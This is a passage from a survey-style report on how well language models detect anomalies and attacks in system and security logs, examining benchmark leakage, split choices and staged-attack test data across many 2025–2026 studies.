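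The number of normal items is unknown, and the meaning of the scores depends on it. With no examples in its prompt, the model had a recall of 85.7% and a precision of 51.4% on HDFS. With 3,000 anomalous sessions, that is 2,571 correct detections and about 2,436 false alarms. If the test set also held 3,000 normal sessions, the model flagged 81% of them and could barely distinguish normal sessions from anomalous ones. If the test set kept the natural anomaly share of 2.9%, it held about 99,000 normal sessions, and the model flagged only 2.5% of them. The F1 score is 0.64 in both cases.

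In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) took 150 short excerpts from each of four logs, with half of the excerpts anomalous, and prompted two models that run on a single workstation. The average F1 was 0.644 for Mistral-Small 22B and 0.560 for Qwen2.5-14B. Both are below the 0.667 that a program would score on balanced data by flagging everything. Patel and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend publishing, alongside F1, the share of items that a model flags. In a smaller test with a single run, retrieving three similar labelled incidents raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average F1 from 0.566 to 0.695.

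Part of the weak result comes from the test's design. Each excerpt has five consecutive lines, but an HDFS label applies to a whole block, whose lines may be far apart in the log. The model may therefore not receive the lines that made the block anomalous.

A third comparison, *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection*, from April 2026, is much more favourable to prompting. It covers the three logs and Spirit, another supercomputer log:

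| Method | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.989 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| Parser and random forest | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.883 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.812 |
| GPT-4, structured prompt and five examples | 0.938 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.786 | 0.769 |

The fine-tuned scores roughly match those of Li and colleagues, but the prompted scores are 0.2 to 0.3 higher. GPT-4 is stronger than the models Li and colleagues used, which may explain some of the gap but does not explain why Llama 3 8B also does so well.

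The April results deserve less weight for three reasons. First, the paper does not describe how it split the data. For the supercomputer logs it uses windows of 20 lines that advance one line at a time, so neighbouring windows share 19 lines, and a random split would put near-copies in both parts. Second, the introduction reports a gain of 8% to 12% from the structured prompt, but the results show a gain of about 3 percentage points. Third, GPT-4 with the structured prompt scores 0.912 on HDFS without examples but 0.891 when 1% of the labels serve as examples, and the paper does not explain the drop.

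The same paper recommends prompting where labels are scarce, because a random forest trained on 1% of the labels scored only 0.713 on HDFS. Yu and colleagues trained a single decision tree on 1% of their HDFS training data and got 0.986. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, so a difference this large probably comes from the data or the set-up. When there are few labels, the advantage of prompting over simple methods is therefore much less certain than it appears from the April figures.

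### Sessions that repeat

Data leakage means that information from the test set reaches a detector before the test. Hadadi, Xu and colleagues, in *LLM meets ML*, use the term for log sequences that appear in both the training and test data. A detector can classify these from memory, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it would handle anything new.

In HDFS, nearly every session is a repeat of this kind. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, by Xiao, Sung and colleagues (October 2026), measures repetition with count vectors, which list how often each template occurs in a session and ignore the order. The sshd session A, A, B, C has the vector (2, 1, 1), and so does A, B, A, C. The 575,061 HDFS sessions have only 589 different count vectors. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions have the same vector as some training session. For BGL windows, the share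 is 88.39%.

In the original version of HDFS, Landauer and colleagues found that two vectors account for 71% of all normal sessions. One appears in 300,011 normal sessions and the other in 96,316.

Yu and colleagues wrote a program that labels test sessions using only its memory of the training sessions. If a test session has the same count vector as a training session, the program copies that session's label. Otherwise, it picks a label at random. On HDFS, it picked at random for 46 of about 115,000 sessions, and its F1 was 0.997. The three neural detectors in the same comparison, including NeuralLog, which uses BERT to read the messages, scored between 0.987 and 0.996.

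Yu and colleagues then kept only one copy of each count vector and reran the detectors. After careful tuning, three simple methods (nearest neighbour, a decision tree and a network with one hidden layer) scored about 0.94, and the neural detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.92. The team concludes that simple methods still perform better without the duplicates.

That conclusion needs some care, because normal sessions repeat much more than anomalous ones, so removing repeats raises the share of anomalies. In the data of Landauer and colleagues, 3% of all sessions are anomalous, but 63% of the distinct count vectors occur in anomalous sessions. Before tuning, two of the neural detectors had a recall of 100% and a precision of about 67% on the reduced data, close to what a program that flags everything would get. The 589 vectors are therefore a small and unusual test, in which false alarms lower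 precision much less than they would on the full data.

Simple methods also do well when the repeats are kept in the data. Landauer and colleagues gave a detector 1% of the normal HDFS sessions, and it flagged any session whose template counts were far from those of every session in that sample. With the best threshold, it reached an F1 of 0.958 in about three seconds. Detectors that used pairs or triples of consecutive templates did worse, with F1 scores of 0.854 and 0.877. This fits Yu and colleagues' remark that the HDFS labels are based on counts. A language model has little chance to benefit from tracking the order of events here, because order contributes little to the labels.

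Landauer and colleagues tried an even simpler rule on BGL. They drew 1% of the normal lines at random, listed their templates, and flagged every other line whose template was not on the list. The rule missed 166 of 348,698 anomalous lines and raised 4,912 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.993. Most faults in BGL have templates that normal lines don't share, as one would expect when administrators identify faults with search patterns.

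This result depended on the random draw, which put templates from every period of the log on the list, whereas a detector in use can learn only from past entries.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

A chronological split imitates that situation. Xiao and colleagues compared it with a random split on six detectors, none of which is a language model. Three use count vectors, one is an LSTM that reads the order of templates, and two use the words in the templates. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, while random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. HDFS sessions have no reliable order in time, so for HDFS they instead kept all sessions with the same count vector on the same side of the split ("grouped"). The table gives average F1 over five runs.

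| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, grouped | BGL, random | BGL, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.934 | 0.976 | 0.423 |
| Counts, random forest | 0.998 | 0.808 | 0.984 | 0.400 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.582 | 0.989 | 0.396 |
| Order, LSTM | 0.993 | 0.502 | 0.916 | 0.282 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.981 | 0.792 | 0.870 | 0.267 |
| Words, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.318 | 0.955 | 0.492 |

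On BGL every detector loses about half of its F1 or more. For comparison, flagging every window in the chronological test would give 0.18.

The ranking of detectors also changes with the split, so a team that chose its detector by the random split would not have picked the best one under the chronological split on either BGL or HDFS. When the split changes from random to chronological, the best detector on BGL changes from XGBoost on counts to XGBoost on words. On HDFS, logistic regression on counts moves from fifth place to first.

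New templates explain much of the fall on BGL. The parser had found 1,524 templates by the end of training, and another 1,222 appeared during the test period. At least one of these new templates appears in 55.5% of the anomalous test windows. Detectors based on counts or order treat all new templates as a single "unknown" event. Detectors based on words can still use any familiar word in a new message, although 418 of the new templates contained none. When Xiao and colleagues let the word-based XGBoost detector learn its vocabulary from the whole log, still without test labels, its average precision rose from 0.676 to 0.796. Many published tests give detectors similar access to later log messages, which they cannot have in use.

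The parser also affects the result. One of its settings controls how similar two messages must be to share a template. Xiao and colleagues tried three values of this setting and a different parser. The average precision of XGBoost on words ranged from 0.617 to 0.741, while XGBoost on counts stayed between 0.432 and 0.460. The difference of 0.12 on words comes from a preprocessing choice and is larger than the gap between many published detectors and their rivals.

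The choice of period matters more still. Xiao and colleagues moved the end of the training data through the log and tested on the next tenth each time:

| Test period (share of the log) | Anomalous windows | Counts, XGBoost | Words, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.3% | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 60% to 70% | 10.8% | 0.376 | 0.663 |
| 70% to 80% | 13.2% | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| 80% to 90% | 5.9% | 0.332 | 0.776 |

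XGBoost using counts falls in average precision from 0.902 to 0.376 between one period and the next, and in the earliest period it beats the version that uses words. When a log changes this much, a detector tested on a single chronological split could look good or bad depending on where the researcher split the log.

The grouped HDFS scores have a similar weakness. One count vector covers more than half of the normal sessions, so results depend on whether it falls in the training set or the test set. For three of the six detectors, the standard deviation of F1 over the five runs was close to or above 0.3. The grouped test is also harder than normal use, where most sessions are repeats, because it measures how a detector handles patterns that were not in its training data. The random split mostly measures how it handles familiar patterns. A security team needs both measurements, since it has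 to keep false alarms on routine activity low and still notice new behaviour.

Splitting the data in time order does not prevent every leak. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists several that remain. For example, overlapping windows may span the boundary between training and test data, or researchers may use the test data to set the alarm threshold.

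One result seems to contradict the drops in score on BGL. Yu and colleagues also split the supercomputer logs by time, and their nearest-neighbour method scored 0.980 on BGL. It deletes every word that contains a digit, finds the training message with the most similar set of words, and copies its label. The method needs no parser, so it can still match a slightly reworded fault message to its older version. It also judges single messages, which is how the administrators labelled them, whereas a window of 100 lines may contain one fault and 99 normal lines. The difference suggests that the large drops come from the combination of new templates, long windows and detectors that cannot interpret unfamiliar messages. It does not show how well a language model, which can interpret them, would do.

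### How far the falls extend to language models

Xiao and colleagues say others should test LogLLM, which combines BERT and Llama 3 8B, in the same way. *LogCDM* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo, 2026) gives a partial answer by comparing its own small detector with the scores that Guan and colleagues published for LogLLM and several older detectors. BGL and Thunderbird have chronological splits and windows of 100 lines.

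| Detector | Trained on labelled anomalies? | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | No | 0.285 | 0.033 |
| LogBERT | No | 0.283 | 0.039 |
| LogLLaMA | No | 0.326 | 0.127 |
| CNN | Yes | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| NeuralLog | Yes | 0.835 | 0.857 |
| LogCDM | Yes | 0.870 | 0.850 |
| LogLLM | Yes | 0.916 | 0.966 |

LogLLM performs much better on later logs than the detectors Xiao and colleagues tested. On BGL, its precision was 86.1% and its recall 97.9%. It missed about 17 of the roughly 800 anomalous windows in the test set and raised about 125 false alarms. DeepLog found slightly more of the anomalies, but only by flagging about half of all windows, as one would expect of a detector that treats every new template as suspicious.

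However, a large language model is not enough on its own to produce a high score. LogLLaMA is built on Llama 2 but processes template numbers, and it scores hardly better than DeepLog. The CNN, a small neural network without a language model, reaches an F1 of 0.810 on BGL after training on labelled anomalies. Learning from labels also raises LogCDM's F1 on BGL from 0.390 to 0.870. LogLLM, with eight billion parameters, scores about 0.11 higher than the CNN and about 0.05 higher than LogCDM, which is roughly 900 times smaller than LogLLM and runs without a graphics card.

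Talukdar and colleagues took the other detectors' scores in these comparisons from the developers of LogLLM rather than running the detectors themselves. They give no score for LogLLM on a random split of BGL, so we don't know how far its score fell. They did test LogCDM on both random and chronological splits. Its F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.870 on BGL, and from 0.984 to 0.930 on HDFS, where they ordered the blocks by first timestamp. A detector that reads text and learns from labels may therefore lose about 0.05 to 0.10 in F1 on a chronological split, though this estimate comes from one small model.

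The Thunderbird scores are based on very few anomalies. All the recalls that Talukdar and colleagues quote for that log are multiples of 1/29 (the CNN's 69.0% is 20 of 29, and LogLLM's 96.6% is 28 of 29), so the test set probably had 29 anomalous windows. Missing one more would lower LogLLM's recall by 3.4 percentage points. The corresponding number of anomalous windows in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* is 27. Talukdar and colleagues give LogCDM's score a margin of ±0.075, so LogCDM could be better or worse than NeuralLog.

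Li and colleagues also used time-ordered data and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the larger of the two models in LogLLM. Their F1 on BGL was 0.998, compared with LogLLM's 0.916. Part of the gap may come from how the two systems feed the log to the model, but the test sets must also have differed. The last fifth of BGL contains about 800 anomalous 100-line windows, and the entire log contains about 4,800. Li and colleagues apparently tested on 3,000 anomalous items, or on 1,000 in each of three runs, so they must have used units shorter than 100 lines or more than the last fifth of the log.

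One of the recalls that Li and colleagues report on Thunderbird is 99.97%, which is possible only with more than 2,800 anomalous test items. The split that Guan and colleagues used has 29 separate anomalous windows. Faults in the supercomputer logs often come in long bursts of nearly identical messages. If Li and colleagues sampled many short pieces of the same bursts, their test would be far easier than Guan and colleagues' test. They do not state the window length, the sample size or the number of repeats, so this is a guess.

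*RationAnomaly* (2025) keeps the BGL data in time order but trains on a sample of 2,000 lines, 15% of them anomalies, and uses test sets of 8,000 entries each. Tests described as "chronological BGL" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a gap of 0.08 between two papers' scores need not reflect any difference between the models.

Removing every test sequence that also occurs in the training data gives a cleaner test of a language model. Hadadi and colleagues did this for FlexLog, which combines a fine-tuned Mistral model with three classical methods. They also made the training and test logs differ, as they would after a software update. Such changes are common. Between versions 2 and 3 of the data-processing program Spark, developers modified 24% of the statements that write log messages, and 14% of the logs from the newer version contained new templates.

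On these harder tests, FlexLog beat every other detector by at least 1.2 percentage points of F1, although it used far less labelled data. On one dataset, its lead grew to as much as 13 points when all detectors were trained on the same small set of 500 sequences. This is better evidence for language models than a score of 0.99 on HDFS, because memorisation cannot explain it. However, FlexLog combines a language model with classical methods, which also contribute to its lead.

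The pretraining data of language models may also have included the test data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research with language models, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it covered. In its experiments on detecting flaws in program code, F1 rose almost in proportion to the amount of test data added to the training data. Outsiders usually cannot check what data a commercial model was trained on.

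HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird have been online for well over a decade, and each line of the BGL file starts with its label. A model pretrained on that file would therefore have been trained on the labels too. Prompted models should benefit most, since they have nothing else to learn the labels from. Their low scores in the tests by Li and colleagues suggest that the benefit was small, at least for those models.

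### The case for keeping these logs

The three logs are still worth using. Real logs can contain passwords, internal machine names and customer data, as Patel and colleagues point out, so few organisations publish theirs. Public logs let anyone repeat an experiment, and the flaws that Yu, Landauer and Xiao describe came to light only because everyone could examine the same data. Finding machine faults is also useful in itself, so an operator of a large computer has good reason to care about a detector's score on BGL.

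The logs can still separate detectors when the test is hard enough. On BGL split chronologically, the scores that Talukdar and colleagues list range from 0.283 to 0.916. The random split of HDFS no longer separates detectors well, since every supervised detector in their comparison scores between 0.979 and 0.997 on it, and so does the lookup program.

The researchers who criticise the benchmarks mostly propose better reporting. Yu and colleagues want anyone who presents a computationally demanding model to compare it with lightweight methods. In *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection*, a random forest takes 0.3 milliseconds per prediction, while GPT-4 takes 890 milliseconds and costs $8.40 per thousand predictions. Xiao and colleagues ask for the share of test patterns that also appear in the training data, the state of the parser when training ended, and results for at least one neighbouring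 period. They would also report how many anomalies a detector finds within a fixed review limit, such as the 1% of windows it ranks as most suspicious.

Adding the lookup program and the score for flagging everything would be useful and take only minutes. Readers could then see that 0.99 is an ordinary score on HDFS. But the labels mark faults, so even with a better split and better reporting, researchers would still need logs that contain intrusions to learn whether a model can detect them.

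## How well do language models find attacks in security logs?

In tests on staged attacks, the best language models find most of the malicious activity, but results vary widely with the model and with how researchers prepare the logs. General-purpose models without special training often catch the attacks but also flag a lot of harmless activity. Few of the studies compare language models with methods that need much less computation. In the most thorough comparison, the simpler method is slightly more accurate and about 10,000 times faster.

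### Models trained on recorded attacks

One approach is to record attacks, label them and fine-tune a model on the labeled logs. Researchers at the University of Dhaka and the University of Alabama did this in *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (June 2026). They recorded 870 sessions of 20 minutes each on Windows computers, 800 of normal use and 70 of attacks. Each recording combines operating system events, network traffic and browser activity, and the full set contains about 2.3 million events.

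In the attack sessions, one researcher played the intruder and another the victim, who gave the intruder remote control of the machine by, for example, opening a disguised file or running a fake installer. The intruder then explored the machine, usually stole saved passwords, copied files out, and in some sessions encrypted or wiped data. The team labelled each malicious event with a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

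The models classified chunks of seven consecutive events as suspicious or normal. A chunk counted as suspicious if at least one of its events was malicious, as in 958 of the 10,606 test chunks (9%). Before fine-tuning, none of the three models could distinguish suspicious chunks from normal ones. Llama-3.2-3B flagged 89% of the suspicious chunks and 88% of the normal ones, and Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged 80% and 82%.

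Phi-4-mini did best after fine-tuning:

| | Judged normal | Judged suspicious | Judged "unknown" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chunks | 9,356 | 281 | 11 | 9,648 |
| Suspicious chunks | 29 | 929 | 0 | 958 |

For suspicious chunks, recall was 97.0%, precision 76.8% and F1 0.86, with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. About one alarm in four was false, and that proportion would be much higher on a network where far fewer than 9% of chunks are suspicious.

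The paper reports two other F1 scores for this model, 0.972 and 0.613, but neither measures attack detection well. The first weights each class by its size, so the normal chunks dominate it. The second is an unweighted average over three classes, one of which is "unknown". No chunk truly belongs to that class, so its F1 is always zero, which lowers the average.

Accuracy is misleading as well:

| Fine-tuned model | Suspicious chunks caught | Normal chunks flagged | Accuracy |
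|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 929 (97.0%) | 281 (2.9%) | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 822 (85.8%) | 220 (2.3%) | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 378 (39.5%) | 171 (1.8%) | 92.8% |
| Program that calls everything normal | 0 | 0 | 91.0% |

Llama had higher accuracy than Qwen, even though it missed 580 attack chunks and Qwen missed 136. Qwen's accuracy was low mainly because it answered "unknown" for 711 normal chunks. The team trained and tested each model only once, so another run might change the ranking. Identifying the attack technique was harder than detecting the attack. Even Phi-4-mini's full answer matched the reference exactly in only 41.6% of cases.

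Only the attacks followed a script, so the models may have learned to recognise the script. In every attack session, the malicious program started in minute 2, the control channel opened in minute 3 and file copying began in minute 15. The control traffic ran through a single tunnelling service, Playit.gg, on two unusual ports. A simple filter for that service and those ports might have caught many of the suspicious chunks, but the paper does not report one. The researchers warn that the models may have picked up patterns of the simulation.

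The model's input also contains a session identifier and the chunk's position in the session. With a fixed timetable, the model could use the position to guess what an intruder would be doing at that point. The identifier would reveal even more if chunks from one session were in both the training and the test data. The paper describes the split only in chunks, but the uneven proportions (80%, 11% and 9%) suggest that whole sessions were kept together, which would rule out that leak. In that case, however, the 958 suspicious chunks would come from only about seven attacks.

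That experiment compared each model only with its own untuned version, so it cannot show whether a much simpler classifier would have done as well. In *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared language models with simpler classifiers on network logs. The traffic came from a laboratory with 105 smart-home devices and included normal use, floods of requests meant to overwhelm a target, traffic from the Mirai family of malware, and scans for weaknesses. The researchers used Zeek, a program that summarises each network connection in one line, with its protocol, duration, data volume and outcome. They removed addresses, ports and timestamps so that no model could memorise the attacker's machine.

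The table shows results after training on 10,000 connections of each kind. F1 is the average over the classes.

| Model | F1, normal or attack | F1, four classes | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.963 | 1,581,027 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.954 | 99,255 |
| Single decision tree | 0.955 | 0.951 | 6,250,000 |
| GPT-Neo 125M, fine-tuned | 0.965 | 0.960 | 158 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.962 | 0.960 | 229 |
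| GPT-2, trained from scratch | 0.958 | 0.951 | 517 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.946 | 0.942 | 105 |

(The speeds are for the two-class task. The tree-based models ran on an ordinary processor and the language models on a small graphics card.)

XGBoost led GPT-Neo by only 0.002 on the two-class task. XGBoost missed 3.3% of the malicious connections and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the normal ones, while GPT-Neo missed 3.8% and wrongly flagged 2.6%. With accuracy this similar, most security teams would choose the faster model.

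GPT-2 did almost as well starting from random weights as from pretrained ones, so knowledge of English contributed little. This is unsurprising, since connection records consist mostly of numbers and codes. The result may not carry over to logs full of commands and file names, which contain more text that a language model can use. The test was also fairly easy, because the training and test connections came from the same recordings and 99.8% of the Mirai connections were attempts that received no reply.

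### Compared with tools that security teams already use

*From Noise to Signal*, published in August 2026, compares language models with two standard monitoring tools, Wazuh and the anomaly detector in OpenSearch. Wazuh applies predefined rules to logs. The OpenSearch detector learns the usual pattern of measurements such as the number of failed logins, and flags large deviations. The researchers ran a monitoring server, an Ubuntu desktop and an attacker's computer as virtual machines on one laptop. They condensed hundreds of login events into 75 scenarios, of which 51 are anomalous, including 20 borderline cases.

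| Detector | Anomalies found (of 51) | Borderline anomalies found (of 20) | False alarms (of 24 normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (22 valid answers) | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

The gap between Llama and the standard tools is large, but the detectors had different inputs. Wazuh and OpenSearch processed the log data, while the language models received English descriptions such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP." Whoever wrote that description had already picked out the relevant log lines and noticed that they shared an address, which is a large part of detecting the attack.

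The prompt also helped the model. It listed seven warning signs, including logins from places too far apart and retries at suspiciously regular intervals, and defined severity in the same terms the researchers had used for their labels. Wazuh had only its predefined rules, although a security team could easily add one for several failed logins followed by a success. *From Noise to Signal* is therefore good evidence that a language model can judge a well-written summary, but it does not show that the model would find more attacks than Wazuh if both started from the same raw log.

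The example sentence also describes an administrator mistyping a password twice. The researchers labelled it as suspicious behaviour that needs investigation, which counts as an anomaly in the scoring. A correct detection in this test may therefore mean only that the model, like the researchers, flagged the behaviour for investigation.

### Detectors that learn only from normal logs

Otsu and colleagues (July 2026) tested CAPTAIN, their perplexity detector for long-running intrusions, on ATLAS, a public dataset of ten staged intrusions. The dataset has about 3.2 million log entries, of which 5.7% are attack-related.

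The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack entry a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The baseline was AIRTAG, an older detector based on a small BERT model.

| Input | AIRTAG, average AUC | CAPTAIN, average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully extracted fields, up to 32 tokens per entry | 0.958 | 0.983 |
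| The same fields, up to 64 tokens | 0.798 | 0.961 |
| Nearly raw entries, up to 512 tokens | 0.684 | 0.929 |

CAPTAIN's advantage is largest on nearly raw logs, so using it would save a security team much of the work of writing parsers. Part of this result comes from smoothing the scores over time, and without smoothing CAPTAIN's average was 0.889. The smoothing filter also uses later entries to score each entry, so a live system would have to wait for them.

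The average of 0.929 is too high, however. On one of the ten intrusions, CAPTAIN tended to rank normal entries as more suspicious than attack entries, with an AUC of 0.254. Otsu and colleagues report this as 0.746, because reversing the decision rule would give that value. But a security team without labels would not know to reverse the rule. Using 0.254 lowers CAPTAIN's average to 0.880, and the same correction lowers AIRTAG's from 0.684 to 0.638. Otsu and colleagues attribute the failure to a large volume of normal entries of a kind found only in that part of the data, another case of harmless but unfamiliar entries looking like an attack.

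Researchers who reran AIRTAG found that its published training and test files still contained the plus or minus sign that marks each entry as malicious or benign. When they deleted these signs, a filter meant to remove false alarms stopped working properly. The attacker's web domain, network address and file name are also the same in all ten intrusions, and the name "payload.exe" appears in about 97% of the attack entries.

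A plain text search for those three strings would separate attack entries from normal ones almost perfectly. CAPTAIN could not have memorised the strings, because it trains only on benign logs. Still, the test largely measures whether a few odd names raise the model's perplexity, and a real intruder could choose less conspicuous names.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, give a general-purpose language model a larger role. They first tried simply prompting a model with logs from individual computers, which did not work well. One log contained about 33 million tokens, far more than the roughly 128,000 that recent models accepted. All the models they tested recognised a known password-stealing tool called WinBrute.exe, but they missed an attack tool that the intruder had renamed "vUgefal". When a log contained no attack, the models tended to flag rare but normal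 behaviour.

Their system, SHIELD, therefore reduces the log before the language model investigates it:

1. A small neural network trained on normal logs scores every event, and SHIELD keeps at most three half-hour windows with the highest scores.
2. The language model picks out highly suspicious commands from those windows.
3. A program collects events connected to these commands, up to a limit of 500.
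4. The language model receives these events, along with counts of how often the same commands ran during normal operation. It lists the malicious processes, files and addresses, and writes an account of the attack.

The table shows how many malicious entities (processes, files and addresses) each system found in three logs from DARPA-E3, a staged exercise run by the US defence research agency. ORTHRUS and Flash are earlier detectors that analyse the log as a graph.

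| Log | Malicious entities | SHIELD | ORTHRUS | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 47 | 15 found, 0 false alarms | 16 found, 15 false alarms | 43 found, 17,272 false alarms |
| THEIA | 123 | 68 found, 3 false alarms | 26 found, 37 false alarms | 117 found, 21,815 false alarms |
| TRACE | 756 | 723 found, 3 false alarms | 3 found, 159 false alarms | 724 found, 73,482 false alarms |

SHIELD raised only six false alarms among more than three million harmless entities, but it missed about two thirds of the malicious ones in CADETS. It also found only 29 of the 136 malicious entities in a simulated Windows 10 log with three overlapping attacks, and raised 42 false alarms. The older detector NodLink found 91 of them but raised 560 false alarms.

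These entity counts reflect fewer independent decisions than they seem to. Once SHIELD identifies a malicious name, it flags every entity with that name, so one correct answer can add many hits. One failure can add just as many misses, and 50 of the 55 misses in THEIA involve the same incomplete command. A single correct lead may be enough for an analyst to uncover the rest of an attack, but the entity counts do not show whether SHIELD missed any attack completely.

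Measured precision also depends on which entities count as malicious. Flash's reported precision was high because its developers counted everything within two steps of a known malicious entity as malicious. When Sun and colleagues counted only entities from the official attack reports, Flash's precision fell below 1%.

On ATLASv2, a newer version of ATLAS with real human activity in the background, SHIELD caught 82% of the attack events and flagged 1.5% of the normal ones. AIRTAG's published results on the same data are probably wrong. They are worse than chance in all ten logs, and in every log the number of attack events equals the number of normal events in SHIELD's results, and vice versa, as if someone had swapped the labels. Depending on where the swap occurred, AIRTAG may have done better than chance, so this comparison is weak evidence.

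The choice of language model made a large difference. Sun and colleagues normally used DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. On THEIA, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.73 with the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they used Llama 3.3 70B instead, the correlation was 0.19.

### Telling attacks from harmless activity

Most alerts that reach a security team are harmless, so a useful test needs realistic harmless cases. AuditBench, which Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues published in June 2026 in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, has 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. The researchers produced 25 scenarios on their own virtual machines and took the other 26 from OpTC, a public dataset of staged attacks.

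Five of the harmless scenarios come from false alarms by another detector, a recent system called Velox. The researchers ran Velox on OpTC logs from before the first attack and extracted the 20 seconds of log around each false alarm they chose.

In the triage task, a model decides whether a scenario contains an attack. It receives the log in chunks of up to 400 lines. Each line records which process did what to which file or address. The table combines the results from both sources.

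| Model | Attacks found (of 10) | Harmless chunks flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 15 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12 (7%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 24 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 133 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 134 (81%) |

An attack counts as found if the model flags any chunk of the scenario. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would find 99% of attacks that span three chunks, so the perfect recall of the two Gemini models is weak evidence that they can detect attacks.

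The false-positive rates are also hard to convert into a number of false alerts. The ten harmless OpTC scenarios contain 145 chunks, and GPT-5 flagged 12 of them. It would have wrongly escalated anywhere from one scenario to all ten, depending on how those 12 chunks were distributed. The published totals also combine the five Velox cases with the other harmless ones, so it is unclear how well the models handled another detector's false alarms.

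In three further tasks, the models had to find particular steps of an attack. They did best at finding stolen data leaving a machine. GPT-5 found all seven cases, with three false alarms. The hardest step to find was lateral movement, an intruder's move from one computer to another. In OpTC, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 7 of 19 such moves, with 30 false alarms, and GPT-5 found only one of the moves.

Prompt wording had a large effect. A second, more specific prompt raised GPT-5 mini's F1 for detecting data theft from 0.12 to 0.62. Part of that gain may not carry over to other logs, because the researchers revised the prompts after examining false alarms on some of the test scenarios.

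Anand and colleagues then examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs" or a script called "login_keys_64bit.bat". Sun and colleagues had the reverse problem with the renamed attack tool. A model that relies too much on names will flag harmless scripts with suspicious names, and an intruder can evade it by choosing an ordinary name.

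Even the researchers found four of the 19 cases ambiguous. In one case, someone had disabled a system integrity check, which may be routine maintenance in one organisation and a serious warning sign in another.

Most other false alarms came from only one or two models, so a security team could filter out many of them by requiring several models to agree before raising an alarm. Anand and colleagues suggest combining models, but they did not measure how many attacks such a rule would miss. The five models in the benchmark date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the exact error rates may be out of date.

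### Common results and artificial tests

Without special training or careful filtering, language models often treat harmless activity as suspicious. This happened with the three small models before fine-tuning, with both Gemini models on audit logs, and with the models that Sun and colleagues prompted directly. The clearest exception is in *From Noise to Signal*, where two models rarely raised false alarms, but people had already summarised the logs.

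Model size does not reliably predict performance. Qwen2.5-1.5B caught more than twice as many attack chunks as the larger Llama-3.2-3B, and the largest language model in the Zeek comparison performed worst. In AuditBench, a smaller model often matched or beat the best large one. SHIELD's results suggest that multi-step reasoning matters more than size, at least for reconstructing an attack.

The test data are a greater limitation than the choice of models:

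| Study | Attacks in the data | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* | 70 sessions based on 50 scripted scenarios | 9% of test chunks |
| *From Noise to Signal* | 51 anomalous login scenarios from one laptop | 68% of scenarios |
| Otsu and colleagues | 10 staged intrusions with shared file names and addresses | 5.7% of entries |
| Sun and colleagues, DARPA-E3 | Staged attacks in three logs | 0.006% to 0.03% of entities |
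| Anand and colleagues, triage task | 10 short attack scenarios | 40% of scenarios |
| Mehavilla and colleagues | Three kinds of network attack | 75% of connections in the four-class test |

Researchers staged all of these attacks, with good reason, since nobody can be sure of having found every trace of a real intruder. But staged attacks can be unusually easy to spot. In *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs*, attack sessions produced about twice as many system events as normal ones, because the intruder had to complete a whole campaign in 20 minutes. An intruder with several weeks could spread the same actions out among normal activity.

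Luck can also greatly affect the score when a test contains few attacks. A model that catches 75% of attacks like those in AuditBench would find ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Thousands of log entries do not help if they come from the same few attacks, because a detector that recognises one file name may get thousands of entries right.

The two fine-tuning studies trained and tested their models on the same kinds of attack, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would detect kinds they were not trained on.

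## Do they recognise types of attack they were not built on?

Detectors usually find fewer attacks when the attack type was missing from their training data or rules. Recall fell by about a tenth in one experiment and by four fifths in another. In the second experiment, the rules that run before the language model raised no alert for most of the new attacks. Language models perform much better when a familiar fault appears in reworded log messages.

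A detector can meet something new in several ways. Take one that has learned to find password guessing in sshd logs:

- The attack type is new if an intruder stops guessing passwords and takes over a session that is already open.
- The system is new if the company installs a remote-access product from another vendor, whose messages share few words with sshd's.
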